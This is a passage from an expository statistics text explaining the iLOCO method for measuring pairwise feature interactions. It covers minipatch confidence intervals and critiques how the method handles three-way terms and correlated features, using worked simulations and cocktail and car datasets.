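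Y = sin(X1) + cos(X2)·X3 + noise.

X2 has no main effect here because X3 averages zero. The selection procedure, which adds one feature at a time, chose exactly the right three features in 86% of runs, compared with 66% for the best of four other methods.

### Leaving features out

A third approach retrains the model without certain features and measures how much worse it predicts. Little, Zheng and Allen (2025), in *iLOCO*, apply the inclusion-exclusion rule to these losses. The name stands for "interaction leave-one-covariate-out". If Δ₁ is the increase in prediction error without X1, Δ₂ the increase without X2 and Δ₁₂ the increase without both, then

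iLOCO₁₂ = Δ₁ + Δ₂ − Δ₁₂.

In the running example with a noise variance of 10, the best possible model has a mean squared error of 10. The error rises to 19 without X1, 16 without X2 and 20 without both. The increases are 9, 6 and 10, so iLOCO is 9 + 6 − 10 = 5. Dividing by Var(Y) = 20 gives 0.25, which matches the result of the formula with four averages.

The two always agree under three conditions: the prediction error is the squared error, the models have learned the true average outcomes, and the features are independent. The reason is that the expression in the one-step correction can be rewritten as

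2·Y·m̂ − m̂² = Y² − (Y − m̂)².

Averaging it over new cases therefore amounts to measuring the model's squared error on them. Combining the four expressions cancels Y² and leaves iLOCO. The main practical difference is that Little and colleagues train a new model for each set of features, while Zhang and Gao average a single model over the features they leave out.

The derivation of iLOCO by Little and colleagues leaves out three-way terms, so iLOCO does not always isolate the pairwise term as they describe. For X1 and X3 in the running example, the pairwise term is zero, but iLOCO is 1, which is the variance component of the three-way interaction.

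In one simulation by Little and colleagues, the only interaction was among X1, X2 and X3, and they treated the pair X1 and X2 as having none. With models trained on half of the data, this pair still had the highest score of all pairs in about a quarter of runs. All three pairs of these variables should have positive and similar scores, so each would have the highest score about a third of the time even if the method worked perfectly. Little and colleagues suggest that splitting the data made the scores unstable, but instability isn't necessary to explain the result.

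Correlated features also make the score harder to interpret. Little and colleagues interpret a positive score as an interaction and a strongly negative one as a sign of two important, correlated features. But a negative correlation can produce a positive score even for an additive function such as X1 + X2, as it can with the usual variance formulas.

### Confidence intervals for iLOCO

Retraining a model for every pair of features takes a lot of computation. Little and colleagues therefore also propose a version that trains thousands of small models, each on a random subset of cases and features called a minipatch. The prediction without X1 and X2 is the average prediction of the small models that used neither. Testing more pairs requires no further training.

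For 500 cases and 20 features, this took 27 seconds on 11 parallel processes, while the H-statistic took 27 hours. For 10,000 cases and 500 features, it took just over three minutes, compared with about an hour and a half for iLOCO with data splitting.

The intervals require few assumptions. With data splitting, the researcher trains the models on one part of the data, calculates the score for each case in the other part, and builds the interval from the average and standard deviation of the scores. The interval is valid in large samples as long as extreme scores are not too common. The minipatch version also needs an error measure that changes at a limited rate with the prediction. Absolute error meets this condition, but squared error does so only if outcomes and predictions are bounded.

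In simulations with a pair of features that did not interact, the 90% intervals from data splitting had the intended coverage once the sample was large enough. The minipatch intervals contained the true value slightly more often than intended.

These intervals, however, cover the score of the models the researcher trained, not the interaction in the outcome. If the models learn poorly, the interval can be valid and still exclude the total interaction index. In most of the simulations, each minipatch model used only two of the ten features, so none could represent a three-way interaction. Zhang and Gao's intervals cover the interaction in the outcome, but only if the regressions are accurate enough.

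Little and colleagues applied the minipatch version to ratings of 15,972 cocktails with 200 possible ingredients. The intervals excluded zero for pairs such as triple sec with agave syrup, and coffee liqueur with espresso. Both interactions are plausible because the paired ingredients occur together in popular drinks.

In a dataset of 1,728 cars, one of the strongest interactions was between "4 doors" and "5+ doors". No car can have both, so this cannot be an interaction in the usual sense. These categories of the same attribute are negatively correlated, which can produce a positive score even if the number of doors does not interact with anything. Treating all the categories of an attribute as one feature, as Zhang and Gao did with the immigrants' attributes, avoids the problem.
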